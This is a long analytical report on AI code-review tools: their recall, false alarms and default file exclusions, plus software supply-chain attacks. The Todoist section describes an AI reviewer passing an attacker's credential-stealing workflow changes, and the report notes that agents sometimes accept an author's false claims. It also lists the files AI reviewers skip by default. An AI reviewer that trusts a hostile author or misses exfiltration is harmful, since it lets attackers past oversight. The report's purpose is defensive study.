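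Maintainers' fixes also included a larger share of bugs that appear only in a particular environment (10.8% compared with 4.7%) or that someone has to see on the screen (3.8% compared with 0.7%). Users run into these bugs when they use the program, whereas agents mostly read code. A colleague reading a diff would also miss many of the bugs that users report, so the contrast is not purely between human and AI reviewers.

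Different AI models tend to find the same bugs. Other models found a known bug 87% of the time when GPT-5.6 Luna had found it in all nine of its runs, and 5% of the time when Luna had never found it. In CRBugBench, merging three reviews from different models worked no better than merging three from the same model. An AI reviewer shifts some attention towards local errors in logic, and a different AI reviewer is likely to do much the same.

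### False alarms

CRBugBench counts only one known bug per task, so usually at least five of the six or so findings in each Opus 5 review were about something else. These will have included both real problems and mistakes, but the benchmark doesn't show how many of each.

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, tested AI reviewers for false alarms. They took a correct and a faulty solution to each of more than 700 small programming tasks and asked five models whether the code did what the task required. The models often rejected correct code, and did so more often when the prompt also asked them to explain the problem and correct it.

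The wording of the longest prompt may be part of the reason. The model has to answer yes or no first, and then explain and fix the code only if the answer is "no". Since the verdict comes first, writing the explanation can't have influenced it. The prompt itself could have, because the model reads all of it before answering, and two of its three steps are about faulty code. A human reviewer given a form mostly for listing faults may feel expected to find some, and a model could respond similarly.

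These results may not carry over to current AI reviewers. The models tested included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, which are far weaker than those in CRBugBench. The tested models judged single functions and couldn't run any code. Jin and Chen propose testing the model's suggested fix against the original code, which would expose many false alarms. An agent that can run code could do the same before reporting a bug.

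More recent evidence shows that counting every finding that doesn't match a known fix as a false alarm can overestimate false alarms. In *PROBE*, no agent had more than 8.1% of its findings match a bug that maintainers later fixed. But when a panel of other models tried to reproduce a sample of the unmatched bugs, it confirmed 84% of those on which it reached a verdict. The researchers graded 180 findings by hand and agreed with the panel on 93% of the cases that both could decide.

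The panel confirmed 64% to 73% of the findings from three of the nine models, including Claude Sonnet 5, and 89% to 95% of those from the other six. Depending on the model, a team could therefore get about one false alarm in every ten findings or one in every three. Even correct findings can be a burden if nobody intends to act on them. Paina and colleagues estimate that maintainers working at their current pace would leave more than two-thirds of the valid findings unfixed for at least ten years.

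Sometimes the label is doubtful. In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026), two agents told an author to update a file because Java 25 was the latest version with long-term support. The study counts this as fabrication because Java 21 was the latest such version at the time of the pull request. Java 25 later took its place, so the agents may have learned this in training and applied it to an older change. The comment was wrong for that pull request, but it wouldn't be a false alarm for a team using the agents today.

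It is unclear how longer searches and comprehensive prompts affect false alarms in pull request reviews. CRBugBench shows that they can raise recall but doesn't check whether the additional findings are correct. In *PROBE*, more reasoning effort raised Luna's recall from 5.3% to 17.3%, and the share of findings that matched a known bug stayed at about 7% as the lists of findings grew longer.

### Kinds of file: one partial test

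CRBugBench can't show whether agents neglect tests, build files or workflow files, because its filtering removed review comments about them. There is no measured recall for bugs in files like the shop's `release.yml`.

The study by Yang, He and Zhou comes closest to filling this gap. It examines agent instruction files, such as `AGENTS.md`, which tell AI coding agents how to behave in a repository. As with build and workflow files, a short edit can have wide effects, but instruction files are written in ordinary prose, and no compiler or test can check whether an instruction is sensible. In 69% of the 2,870 pull requests studied, the instruction file was submitted with other files, most often code. A third of the pull requests received a review that did not address the instruction file.

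AI reviewers skipped these files less often than people did. The table shows how many pull requests received at least one comment raising a real concern about the instruction file.

| Who reviewed the pull request | Pull requests | With a real concern about the file |
|---|---|---|
| People only | 882 | 242 (27%) |
| AI only | 484 | 194 (40%) |
| People and AI | 530 | 353 (67%) |

Pull requests that only AI reviewed were more likely to get a substantive comment than those that only people reviewed, which fits poorly with the paper's title. The projects chose their own reviewers, though, so the three groups may differ in other ways.

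AI reviewers commented more often on formatting and spelling, which took up 19.0% of their comments and 2.8% of human ones. Human reviewers more often pointed out that something was missing (24.6% compared with 5.4%), and they were almost the only ones to ask whether a rule should exist at all. On this evidence, AI reviewers add comments on a neglected kind of file but leave most questions of judgement to people.

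The researchers then had three coding agents review 446 of these pull requests and checked how many of 1,912 human concerns they raised. The share ranged from 1.3% for Codex to 3.9% for OpenCode. The test was strict, since an agent got credit only when a passage in its review made the same point as the human comment, and not for other valid points. The pull requests averaged more than four human concerns each, while the model behind Codex reported only two or three findings per review in CRBugBench. Nearly a third of the Codex reviews were shorter than 600 characters.

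The agents also did not review ordinary source code under the same rules, so there is no way to tell how much of the low score comes from the kind of file and how much from the scoring. A proper test for the shop's files would place equally serious bugs in production code, tests, build files and workflow files, and score them all the same way.

### Position in a long input

CRBugBench does not test file order either. Nobody appears to have tested an AI reviewer by moving the same bug from the first file to the last, as Fregnan and colleagues did with people, and the large study of file order by Rahman and colleagues has no AI counterpart. The nearest evidence comes from studies of whether language models overlook information at certain places in a long text.

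Early results on code resembled the human pattern. *Large Language Models for In-File Vulnerability Localization* (2025) reports that models were less likely to detect a security flaw if it was near the end of a file or in a large file. Dividing files into smaller pieces raised recall by up to 95% for some kinds of flaw. But *SoK* (2025), a study of security in AI coding tools, found no significant effect of position within individual functions. The two results are compatible because a function is usually much shorter than a file, so position should have less effect.

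In another test, *Robustness and Reasoning Fidelity of Large Language Models* (2026) placed relevant information at the start, middle or end of long inputs and asked questions about the code. Most models did best with the information at the end, particularly in COBOL, an old business programming language. They had less trouble with Java, and the leading models stayed fairly stable on it as inputs grew. If position effects depend this much on the language and the task, nobody can use them to predict which file in a diff an agent will neglect.

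The most systematic recent test used maths problems instead of code. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, put a school maths problem in the middle or at the end of a long input and filled the rest with other text. They tested nine models, four of them newer releases. When the filler consisted of solved problems, three of the four newer models did about equally well in both positions, even with 64,000 tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one). The fourth, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, scored 32 percentage points lower when the problem was in the middle, compared with 88 points lower for its predecessor.

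When the filler consisted of unsolved problems, all four newer models did worse on a problem placed in the middle, by 16 to 56 points. Position itself may have little to do with this, since a model given hundreds of unsolved problems may fail to identify which one to answer. A code reviewer with clear instructions doesn't have that difficulty. With unrelated prose as filler, position had almost no effect on most of the older models.

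Models don't always do worst in the middle of a text, either. In *MGAL* (2026), a benchmark for long texts, they were least accurate in the middle on tasks about words and paragraphs but most accurate there when choosing a missing sentence. The researchers attribute the better result to superficial clues rather than a good grasp of the text.

These findings are even harder to apply to file order when the reviewer is an agent. A model given the whole diff at once receives the files in a fixed sequence, but an agent can open them in any order, search for related code and return to a file just before writing its review. In the maths test, repeating the problem at the end of a shorter input brought accuracy back to within four points of normal for all nine models. Rereading a file late in the review might help an agent in a similar way, if something prompts it to go back.

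## AI reviewers in daily use: what they are shown and what teams do with them

In a benchmark, an agent usually gets the whole change to inspect. In daily use, the product's settings determine which changed files the model considers, how much work it does and which of its findings the developer sees. If the product skips a file, even an excellent model won't report a bug in it, but changing the settings might fix that.

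Copilot code review, the AI reviewer built into GitHub, would apparently review only three of the four files in the shop's pull request, because `build.gradle` is on GitHub's list of excluded files.

### Files that AI reviewers skip by default

GitHub's autumn 2026 documentation lists dependency management files, logs and SVG images as file types that Copilot doesn't review. A more detailed page, *Files excluded from GitHub Copilot code review*, adds folders that usually hold third-party or automatically generated code. Its examples include lock files, some configuration files and several build files. They include `build.gradle` but not `pom.xml` or `CMakeLists.txt`, the two build files that Nejati and colleagues' study of human reviewers used as examples. They don't include tests or workflow files either. Since these are only examples, Copilot may also skip files that the page doesn't mention.

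Other vendors exclude different files. CodeRabbit, which sells an AI reviewer, gives examples of what to leave out, including lock files, binaries (files that aren't text, such as compiled programs) and generated code. Bito's *Excluding files, folders, or branches with filters* lists exclusions mostly by file extension, including XML, JSON, `.yml` and Markdown files. The shop's workflow file, `release.yml`, matches one of those patterns, so Bito's reviewer would skip it unless the team changed the default.

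The table compares these defaults with the evidence on human reviewers.

| Kind of file | Human reviewers | Skipped by default |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Comment less often than on production code in the same change | Not among the kinds these vendors name |
| Build files | Comment about half as often as on production code | Some by Copilot; those in XML or JSON by Bito |
| Workflow files | No comparable figures | By Bito if the name ends in `.yml` |
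| Lock files | No comparable figures | By Copilot and CodeRabbit; those in JSON by Bito |
| Generated code | No comparable figures | By Copilot and CodeRabbit |
| Documentation | No comparable figures | By Bito if written in Markdown |

Build files are the clearest overlap between what human reviewers neglect and what AI reviewers aren't shown. An AI reviewer might make up for a team's lack of expertise there, but a team that uses Gradle and keeps Copilot's defaults doesn't get that help. AI reviewers are shown tests, so if they neglect them, the cause is probably in the model or its instructions.

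Vendors leave files out partly to save money and partly to avoid useless comments. CodeRabbit states that exclusions keep reviews "focused and fast". In *Add file exclusion patterns for AI Assistant PR review*, Kozák asked for the same feature in OneDev, a code hosting tool, because reviewing lock files and other generated files wasted tokens and produced unhelpful comments. A lock file can run to thousands of lines, and the cost of a Copilot review generally rises with the size of the pull request. A comment on generated code may be pointless, since the generator will overwrite any correction the next time it runs.

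These reasons are weaker for `build.gradle`, which is usually short and written by hand. GitHub probably excludes it because it lists dependencies, which other tools can check. For example, Copilot's coding agent compares new dependencies with a database of known vulnerabilities (Pogorelec, 2026, *GitHub scans the code your pull request never touched*). But this kind of check covers only the libraries, so it won't catch an edit to the build instructions that leaves a file out of the finished program.

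Skipping a file does less harm if the human reviewer knows about it. Since 6 November 2026, Copilot's overview comment has listed skipped files under "Files not reviewed", with the reason for each (GitHub, *Copilot code review* update, 2026). CodeRabbit leaves excluded files out of its summary of the change, though they still appear in GitHub's full list of changed files. A reviewer who relies on CodeRabbit's summary could easily forget that `build.gradle` changed.

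### Limits that teams can change

Until 27 August 2026, Copilot refused to review pull requests with more than 300 files or 20,000 lines (GitHub, 2026). It now accepts them, but it doesn't necessarily review the three-hundredth file as well as the first. In CRBugBench, agents were less likely to find a bug in a large diff, even without such a limit. Some teams still warn their developers about size. The UK Ministry of Justice, for example, notes in a guide for one of its teams that Copilot's coverage may vary with the size and content of a change.

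Copilot also used to stop reading the instruction file that a team writes for the reviewer after 4,000 characters, so a rule near the end of a long file had no effect. GitHub (2026) removed this limit on 12 June. In the same update, Copilot code review began to respect content exclusions, the settings administrators use to keep certain files or folders away from Copilot. An organisation may have good reasons to exclude sensitive files, but it then needs somebody else to review them.

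Teams can also direct the reviewer's attention without excluding anything. GitHub lets them write instructions for the whole repository or for particular paths, and suggests using an `AGENTS.md` file to explain which parts of the code need closer review. The shop could ask Copilot to check every change to a workflow file for unnecessary access to credentials. An instruction may not be able to make Copilot review `build.gradle`, though, since GitHub's page on exclusions describes no way to override them. CodeRabbit does let teams include files it would otherwise skip.

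But filters can exclude more than a team intends. Suppose a team wants CodeRabbit to ignore all JSON files except `package.json`, which lists a JavaScript project's dependencies. It might write one pattern that excludes all JSON files and another that includes `package.json`. CodeRabbit's documentation warns that this combination excludes every file. The include pattern limits the review to files called `package.json`, and the exclude pattern then removes those too.

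Copilot's automatic review also happens only once per pull request, unless a team turns on reviews of new pushes. If the developer corrects `Discount.java` in response to a comment and introduces a new bug, Copilot won't review the correction until someone asks it to. The correction may deserve more scrutiny than the original, because agents in CRBugBench were worse at spotting bugs in bug-fixing changes than in new features.

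A model can also receive the right file but too little of the surrounding code. *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (2025) describes a tool that gives the model the methods containing the changed lines as context. This keeps reviews fast and cheap. But if the shop's checkout page applied the discount twice, a model that received only the changed method in `Discount.java` could not detect it. Copilot can explore the whole repository. In its *Copilot code review* (2026) update of 17 November, GitHub announced a preview in which Copilot can also read related public repositories. That should help with bugs that depend on distant code, if the agent looks in the right place.

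### What the reviewer prioritises and what it leaves out

In March 2026, GitHub's *Copilot code review now runs on an agentic architecture* (2026) promised findings that prioritise correctness and architectural integrity, with less noise. GitHub now offers several levels of review effort. Its documentation describes Lite as fast feedback on common problems such as bugs, security flaws and inconsistent style. Balanced spends longer on complex logic, security-sensitive code and changes that affect several services. Max is meant for a final check before the merge. GitHub made Balanced the default in its 2 October update, *Copilot code review* (2026).

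*GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports GitHub's results for the three levels. All three levels now use several AI reviewers that work independently before Copilot combines their findings.

| | Lite | Balanced | Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| How Copilot filters findings | Voting | Another AI reviewer checks them | Another AI reviewer checks and combines them |
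| Issues caught, GitHub's estimate | 57% | 61% | 67% |
| Median cost | $0.19 | $1.18 | $7.90 |
| Median time | About 4 minutes | About 4 minutes | 12 minutes |

Max costs about 42 times as much as Lite, and GitHub estimates that the share of issues it catches is ten percentage points higher. The two results aren't fully comparable, because GitHub tested Lite and Balanced on 1.4 million pull requests, including external ones, and Max on 30,000 internal reviews at GitHub and Microsoft. The percentages also cover all file types together, so a reviewer could score well overall but do poorly on build or workflow files.

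Voting has a less obvious effect on which bugs get through. In Lite, Copilot publishes a finding only if enough of the four reviewers report it. Suppose that two have to agree and that each reviewer independently notices a certain bug with probability *p*. The chance that Copilot publishes it is then:

1 − (1 − *p*)⁴ − 4*p*(1 − *p*)³

The second term removes the cases in which nobody notices the bug, and the third removes those in which only one reviewer does. If *p* is 70%, Copilot publishes the bug 92% of the time. If *p* is 10%, it publishes the bug only 5% of the time, although at least one of the four reviewers notices it in 34% of reviews. Voting therefore makes obvious bugs more likely to reach the developer and hard-to-spot ones less likely. Both effects are weaker in practice because real reviewers will tend to notice the same things, especially when they run on the same model.

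Voting is meant to discard false alarms, which also tend to come from a single reviewer. Balanced and Max have another way to discard them, because the additional reviewer can look for evidence outside the diff. In one of GitHub's examples, a reviewer warned that an app could crash when a product was missing, but code in another file already handled that case. This method can keep a correct finding that only one reviewer made, if the additional reviewer confirms it.

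GitHub also found that mixing models helped. On ReviewBench, its benchmark of 219 open-source changes, a combination of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught 66.2% of critical bugs at a budget of $3 per review, compared with 61.3% for the best single-model set-up. In CRBugBench, however, merging reviews from different models worked no better than merging reviews from the same one. The newer models may complement each other better, or the results may differ because of the benchmarks or how each team merged the findings. The gap of five percentage points on ReviewBench is also suggestive at most, because the benchmark has only 219 changes.

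The November preview added a setting called Adaptive, with which Copilot estimates the complexity and risk of each pull request and picks the level of effort. GitHub's examples are a documentation update, which may need only Lite, and a change to authentication, which benefits from Max. Human reviewers make similar judgements, sometimes badly. A one-line edit to a build file, for example, can look routine but affect commands in many other files. The announcement gives no figures on how often Adaptive underestimates a change, so it is unclear whether the setting would correct or repeat the human habit of passing over such files. Each review shows which level Copilot chose, so teams can audit the choice.

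### From comments to approvals

GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* reports that Copilot accounts for more than one in five code reviews on GitHub. By default, Copilot only leaves comments, and people decide whether to approve the change.

Since 1 September 2026, administrators have been able to let GitHub's Copilot submit an approval that counts towards the number a repository requires before a merge (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The feature is in public preview and off by default. Every Copilot review also assesses whether the change is ready to approve, but that assessment alone doesn't count towards the requirement. If the author pushes new commits after Copilot has approved, GitHub dismisses the approval, as it would a colleague's.

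Cornelißen (2026), in *Copilot darf jetzt Pull Requests freigeben*, discusses how Copilot's ability to approve pull requests affects the four-eyes principle, the rule that a second person must check important work. Many organisations enforce this rule by requiring approvals. If a repository requires only one, Copilot can provide it even though a second person may not have read the change. Cornelißen thinks GitHub designed the feature better than the headline suggests, but advises teams to speak to someone outside the development team before turning it on.

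The shop's main difficulty is that Copilot's approval would also cover `build.gradle`, which Copilot skips. Administrators can reduce the risk by choosing which file paths Copilot may approve. For example, they could let it approve ordinary source code and documentation but keep build and workflow files for people. This would be a sensible use of the evidence on neglected files, but a team that doesn't notice its build files is unlikely to think of them when writing the rule.

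GitHub is stricter about code that Copilot wrote. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, if a developer asks Copilot to make a change in a repository that requires approvals, that developer's approval doesn't count, and another reviewer has to approve the change. This treats the person who requested the code much like its author, which seems right. It isn't clear from the September announcement whether Copilot's code review can be the other reviewer. A team that turns on approvals should find out, because the rule loses much of its value if one Copilot agent can approve another's work.

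CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, told VentureBeat that most of the company's own low-risk changes go out without human review. It tracks the defects each engineer introduces, and sends an engineer's changes to a human reviewer if that engineer has released risky ones without asking. How well this works depends on recognising risky changes in advance. GitHub still advises teams to supplement Copilot's feedback with a human review, and the Ministry of Justice's guide treats the feedback as advisory.

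### What developers do with AI comments

Vendors' figures show their products' average performance, but little about what happens in a particular team. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) studied a company that had given 238 practitioners across ten projects access to an AI reviewer based on the open-source tool Qodo PR Agent. The study focused on three projects with 4,335 pull requests, of which 1,568 (36%) had an automated review.

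Developers marked 73.8% of the AI's comments as resolved. This figure may overstate how many problems they fixed, because developers can also resolve a comment just to get it out of the way. In a survey, most practitioners reported only a minor improvement in code quality. Both results are compatible with a tool that makes many correct but unimportant suggestions, as GPT-4 did in the experiment by Tufano and colleagues.

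GitHub has since made this kind of evidence easier to interpret. In August 2026, it began letting developers choose "Addressed", "Won't fix" or "Incorrect" as the reason for resolving a Copilot comment. In September, Copilot began resolving its own comments when a later commit deals with them, as GitHub's *Auto-resolution and analysis updates in Copilot code review* (2026) explains. This saves developers some work, but it relies on the model's assessment of whether the fix was adequate.

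GitHub's recent tests suggest that most comments now point to something real. Balanced had the highest share, at 75%, and averaged just over one finding per review. About one comment in four would be mistaken, which is manageable if the total stays this low. But a review with one comment gives a team no visible sign that the AI examined the rest of the change. If Copilot doesn't comment on `DiscountTest.java`, it could have checked the test and found it sound, or found a problem and filtered it out.

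None of these figures breaks down AI comments by kind of file. The closest evidence is still the study by Yang, He and Zhou, which covers only agent instruction files. Nobody appears to have published a comparison like Spadini and colleagues' for AI comments on production and test files in the same change. The data should exist, since GitHub's API (the interface other programs use to request data) has identified Copilot's reviews and comments since November 2026.

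### Do people look less where an AI has already looked?

Two findings give reason to expect this. Developers who started from GPT-4's review concentrated on the lines it mentioned, and some projects received fewer comments on tests after adopting GitHub Actions. Neither finding comes from a team using a current AI reviewer, though, and surveys of such teams give only indirect evidence.

*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) summarises the LeadDev AI Code Review Report 2026, a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe. The report's sponsor, CodeRabbit, has an interest in showing that human review can't keep up. Of the respondents, 47% said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review code that those agents wrote. This figure doesn't measure how much AI-written code agents review, or whether people also look at the same changes.

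82% said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before the merge. However, 58% said they understand the intent of the code but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. Any record would count a diff read for its intent as reviewed, but that reading could easily miss a bug like the shop's discount condition, where the intent is clear and one comparison is wrong.

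Among respondents, 74% said that a person always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags. This is reassuring about false alarms but has little bearing on missed bugs, because a reviewer could check every AI comment carefully and read nothing else. It would be more useful to ask how often reviewers find a problem in a file on which the AI made no comment.

Workload could produce the same neglect without any trust in AI, because reviewers with more and larger changes to read will skim more of them. Two-thirds of respondents said pull requests had grown, and half said the number opened per developer had risen by at least 25%. In a separate ArmorCode survey of 200 security and technology leaders, reported by Pogorelec, 40% named the volume of AI-generated code awaiting human review as their top software security challenge. And 68% of LeadDev's respondents said reviewers don't consistently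 know which changes need deeper scrutiny, so reviewers may not spend their time on the changes that need it most.

Practitioners' own accounts can help explain how these pressures work. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) tries to build a causal theory from such accounts, including Reddit threads about AI coding tools. In one thread, a poster asks, "how do you actually review AI generated code?" These discussions are a good source of explanations to test but a poor guide to how common a problem is, because people with strong opinions or bad experiences are more likely to post and, as the experiment on file order suggested, people may not notice where their attention has lapsed.

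GitHub's newer statistics are closer to observed behaviour, but they don't yet answer the question. GitHub's *Usage metrics API adds pull request review stages* (2026) introduced figures for how long pull requests wait for a first review, how long reviewing lasts and how long the merge takes afterwards. In that release, the figures cover only pull requests written and reviewed by people. They also measure elapsed time for a whole pull request, so a reviewer who opens it, takes a break and approves it an hour later appears to have spent an hour on it.

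The files Copilot skips allow a better test of whether people look less where it has looked. If they do, they should comment less on the files it reviews and about as often as before on the files it skips. Suppose that people in projects using Gradle commented on 14% of production files before adopting Copilot and 10% afterwards, but on 7% of `build.gradle` files, which Copilot skips, in both periods. A general increase in workload would probably have reduced both figures, so a fall in only the first would point to Copilot. Researchers would still need to compare these projects with similar ones that did not adopt Copilot, in case something else affected production code at the same time.

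Even that result would have two possible explanations. People might have stopped reading the production code closely, or they might have read it just as closely and left out comments that Copilot had already made. To tell which, researchers would have to check whether people had become less likely to catch the bugs that Copilot missed. This requires good records of escaped defects, which only 22% of LeadDev's respondents said their organisations track, compared with 30% for AI token use.

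## Known attacks and what deliberate placement changes

The bugs discussed so far were accidents, or researchers' imitations of accidents. Someone who adds harmful content on purpose chooses the file it goes into and writes the description the reviewer reads. A gap in attention that lets through a few extra accidental bugs could therefore matter much more in a deliberate attack.

Public incidents are the most direct evidence, but they are a skewed sample. A company that rejects a suspicious pull request has little reason to report it publicly, so most known cases are ones that review failed to stop. Although these cases can't show how often review works, they do show what kind of file contained the harmful change and whether anyone had a real chance to see it.

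### xz Utils: test data and release archives

XZ Utils is a set of file-compression programs included in most versions of Linux. In February and March 2024, the project published two releases containing a backdoor. On some systems, the backdoor could have let an attacker run commands through SSH, the usual way to log in to a server remotely. On 29 March, the US cybersecurity agency CISA advised users to go back to an earlier version.

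Part of the harmful content was in the project's test data. Compression programs are tested on sample files, including deliberately damaged ones, and these are binary files, which a diff can't show as readable text. The rest was in the release archives, the source code packages from which Linux distributions usually build their own copies. These archives contained a change to the build instructions that was missing from the public repository, so even someone who had read every change there would not have seen it.

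Few people could have objected to the changes. They came from someone using the name Jia Tan, who had contributed for more than two years and become a maintainer with the right to add files and publish releases. Lasse Collin, the original maintainer, had run the project largely alone, as an unpaid hobby. The distributions' packagers could have compared the release archives with the repository, but such archives often include generated files that the repository lacks, so a difference alone would not have looked suspicious.

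Andres Freund, a developer at Microsoft, found the backdoor because logins on a test machine took about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to the compression library and reported it on a public security mailing list about five weeks after the first bad release. By then, the bad releases had mainly reached testing and development versions of Linux distributions.

The case only loosely fits the evidence on neglected tests, because Spadini and colleagues studied test code, which reviewers can read. With a binary file, a reviewer can only ask where it came from and how to recreate it. An AI reviewer could ask that too, though some products skip binary files by default. No human or AI reviewing pull requests would have been shown the release archive.

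### Todoist: workflow files and an AI reviewer

Todoist is a to-do list app with more than 50 million users. On 22 November 2026, an attacker began using a stolen credential for the system that manages its source code. Lazzaroni (2026), in *Todoist : une cyberattaque expose les données de milliers d'utilisateurs*, gives a timeline. The attacker altered workflow files in three repositories to obtain more credentials. By 6:06 UTC the next morning, they had a credential with administrator rights over the employee login system. Just after 9:00 they could reach the production databases, and around 12:45 they downloaded the email addresses and password hashes (scrambled copies of passwords) of about 6% of users. Todoist found no changes to the app's own code.

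The company's monitoring exposed the attacker at 17:01 UTC on 23 November by flagging an unexpected administrator account. That was almost 27 hours after the first use of the stolen credential and more than four hours after the download.

Doistbot, an AI reviewer built by Todoist's engineers, had reviewed the changes much earlier. Less than three weeks before the breach, Prasad (2026), in *State-of-the-art code reviews for less than $2*, described it as a complement to human review that handled about 4,500 reviews a month. The account of what went wrong comes from posts on X by Todoist's chief executive, Amir Salihefendić, quoted on a small technology site by Faisal (2026) in *Todoist's AI Code Reviewer Waved Through the Hacker's Data-Theft Code, CEO Admits*. Salihefendić wrote that the reviewer had treated the attacker's pull requests "like completely normal PRs", whereas a junior developer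 would have raised the alarm.

Salihefendić's first explanation was that the team "didn't have enough guardrails" to make the reviewer look for data exfiltration, the unauthorised copying of data out of a system. A day later he added that the pull requests came from a trusted developer's account, which he regarded as the root of the problem because the attackers had hacked a developer first. Todoist's leading theory is that they got in through an employee's device, but it has not confirmed this.

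The explanation about instructions is plausible, since human reviewers also found far more flaws when Braz and colleagues told them to focus on security. But almost nobody in that experiment noticed the logged passwords without the instruction, which gives some reason to doubt that a junior developer would have done better. The changes at Todoist may have been far more blatant, and Salihefendić has presumably seen them, but an attack looks more obvious once you know it is there.

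The attacker could submit changes because they had a trusted account. That doesn't explain as well why the reviewer passed them, since a workflow that sends credentials to an outsider is a problem whoever wrote it. Trust may still have played a part. In CRBugBench, agents sometimes accepted an author's mistaken claim about what the code did, which is more dangerous when the author is lying. A colleague might also have trusted a familiar name.

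It isn't clear which of Doistbot's models examined these pull requests, so this case doesn't show that the strongest models can't recognise this kind of attack. Salihefendić believes that Doistbot uses OpenAI's Astra 6.2, but it also uses open models and routes reviews between models to control costs. It also isn't clear whether a colleague looked at the pull requests or whether the changes needed anyone's approval.

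Todoist added a check for data exfiltration on 24 November, a day after it had locked the attacker out. Salihefendić says that the reviewer now detects such attempts, and that models won't do so "out of the box". The check's value depends on how well it detects attacks unlike the one the team had just investigated, and on how often it raises false alarms. At 4,500 reviews a month, wrongly flagging 1% of changes would produce 45 false alarms and probably no correct ones. Developers could soon learn to ignore them. Limiting the check to workflow files would greatly reduce the false alarms, but an attacker could also do harm through other files.

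A warning on the first day could have made a difference, because about 16 hours passed between the first use of the stolen credential and the attacker gaining administrator rights. But 22 November was a Sunday, so a comment on a pull request might have gone unread until Monday. A check that blocked the merge would not have depended on anyone reading it.

The password manager company 1Password (2026) reported a similar intrusion in the same month. An attacker used an employee's GitHub account to push malicious code to the company's backend services and copied customers' names and email addresses, but not the contents of their password vaults. 1Password doesn't say whether a human or an AI reviewed the code.

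### LiteLLM: a refusal that an owner's token overrode

LiteLLM is an open-source tool that lets programs use many AI models through one interface. On 21 October 2026, its official release process published a version that stole credentials from the computers where people installed it. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, traces the attack to a configuration file that someone had added to a public repository in May. The file contained the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. The team soon noticed and removed the file but never revoked the key.

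In October, an attacker used the key to get into the tool and found an unrestricted GitHub token belonging to an owner of the organisation. The attacker used it to run altered workflows in internal repositories and obtain two engineers' tokens.

Review had no chance to stop the altered workflows, because the attacker ran them from side branches without merging anything. It did work at the next stage, when the attacker tried to change the repository that controls releases and couldn't get the approval required to merge. So the attacker used the owner's token to switch off the restrictions and pushed the change anyway.

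The release would normally have needed approval from a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. That week, the team had relaxed the rule to publish fixes faster, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker used one engineer's token to start it and another's to approve it. In the record, two engineers would have appeared to agree to the release, although neither had done anything. Wang points out that the attacker could also have used the owner's token to remove the stricter rule, but thinks the attacker preferred two identities because they attracted less notice.

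A researcher at the security company Upwind reported the bad release about half an hour after it appeared, according to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026). PyPI, the main public index of Python packages, blocked it about 75 minutes later. By then it may have spread widely. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, cites an estimate by the security company Wiz of about 49,000 downloads, though some may have been automated or repeated.

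A better human or AI reviewer would have changed little in October. The best opportunity was probably in May, when a reviewer or an automatic scan might have spotted the key before it became public. Even then, revoking the key would have been enough.

### Average and worst-case detection

If an attacker does have to get past a reviewer, the reviewer's average performance can be misleading. Suppose that a team's changes fall into two categories. Category A makes up 90% of them, and reviewers detect 80% of the problems there. Category B makes up the other 10%, and reviewers detect only 20%. If accidental bugs are spread evenly over all changes, the share that reviewers miss is:

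0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 80% = 26%

An attacker who knows about the gap and can use either category will choose B, where reviewers miss 80%. Suppose the team can make only one improvement.

| | Average miss rate | Worst miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 26% | 80% |
| Detection in A rises from 80% to 95% | 12.5% | 80% |
| Detection in B rises from 20% to 80% | 20% | 20% |

Improving A halves the number of accidental bugs that get through but does nothing to stop this attacker. Improving B helps less with accidental bugs but cuts the attacker's chance of success to a quarter. A team that compares AI reviewers by their overall scores would choose the first improvement and might believe it had become safer against both accidental bugs and the attacker.

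This is why the lack of separate figures for workflow files in both CRBugBench and GitHub's estimates for Copilot matters more for security than for ordinary quality.

The detection rate for accidental bugs may also be a poor guide to deliberate ones. An attacker can try to make a change look routine, which should lower the rate. But a harmful change has to do something the project doesn't need, and a reviewer who asks what each line is for may notice that more easily than a subtle arithmetic error. Without measurements of both effects, neither the 80% nor the 20% should be read as a forecast for attacks.

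### What stops attackers from always facing the lowest rate

The worst-case figure assumes an attacker who knows where reviewers pay least attention. Many won't, especially in closed-source projects, where they can't read old reviews. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of knowing about category B and, without that knowledge, picks changes in the same proportions as accidental bugs. The expected miss rate is then halfway between 26% and 80%, or 53%. Even with the attacker's knowledge this limited, improving A would reduce the rate only to about 46%.

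Attackers also choose files for what the files can do. At Todoist and LiteLLM, the workflows gave access to credentials, which is reason enough to alter them even if reviewers read them closely. There is no evidence that either attacker studied review habits. In xz Utils, concealment seems a likelier motive, since the content was in places where a reader of the repository would see little or nothing. Whatever the motive, if the most useful files for an attacker are also among the least reviewed, the attacker benefits from the gap even without knowing about it.

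An attacker needs access before any of this matters. Jia Tan spent more than two years earning trust, and the other attackers used stolen credentials. Protecting accounts therefore reduces the risk in every category, which better reviewing can't do.

An attack that takes several changes should, in theory, be easier to catch. If reviewers have an independent 20% chance of stopping each of three changes, the chance that they stop at least one is:

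1 − 0.8³ = 48.8%

The chances are independent only if the reviewers have different blind spots. When one AI reviewer with the same instructions looks at all three, it is likely to make the same mistake each time, so the chance stays closer to 20%. Todoist's attacker altered workflows in three repositories, and the reviewer does not appear to have raised concerns about any of the changes.

Review is only one of several checks. In June 2026, an attacker hijacked a co-founder's GitHub account at gpt-pilot, an open-source AI coding tool, and pushed code that would have stolen credentials. Kurmi (2026), in *Pythagora-io/gpt-pilot Compromised on GitHub*, reports that an automatic style checker blocked the build twice because the code was badly formatted, and the attacker gave up. Projects shouldn't rely on attackers making formatting mistakes, but a check with a completely different purpose can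 fail in different places from a reviewer.

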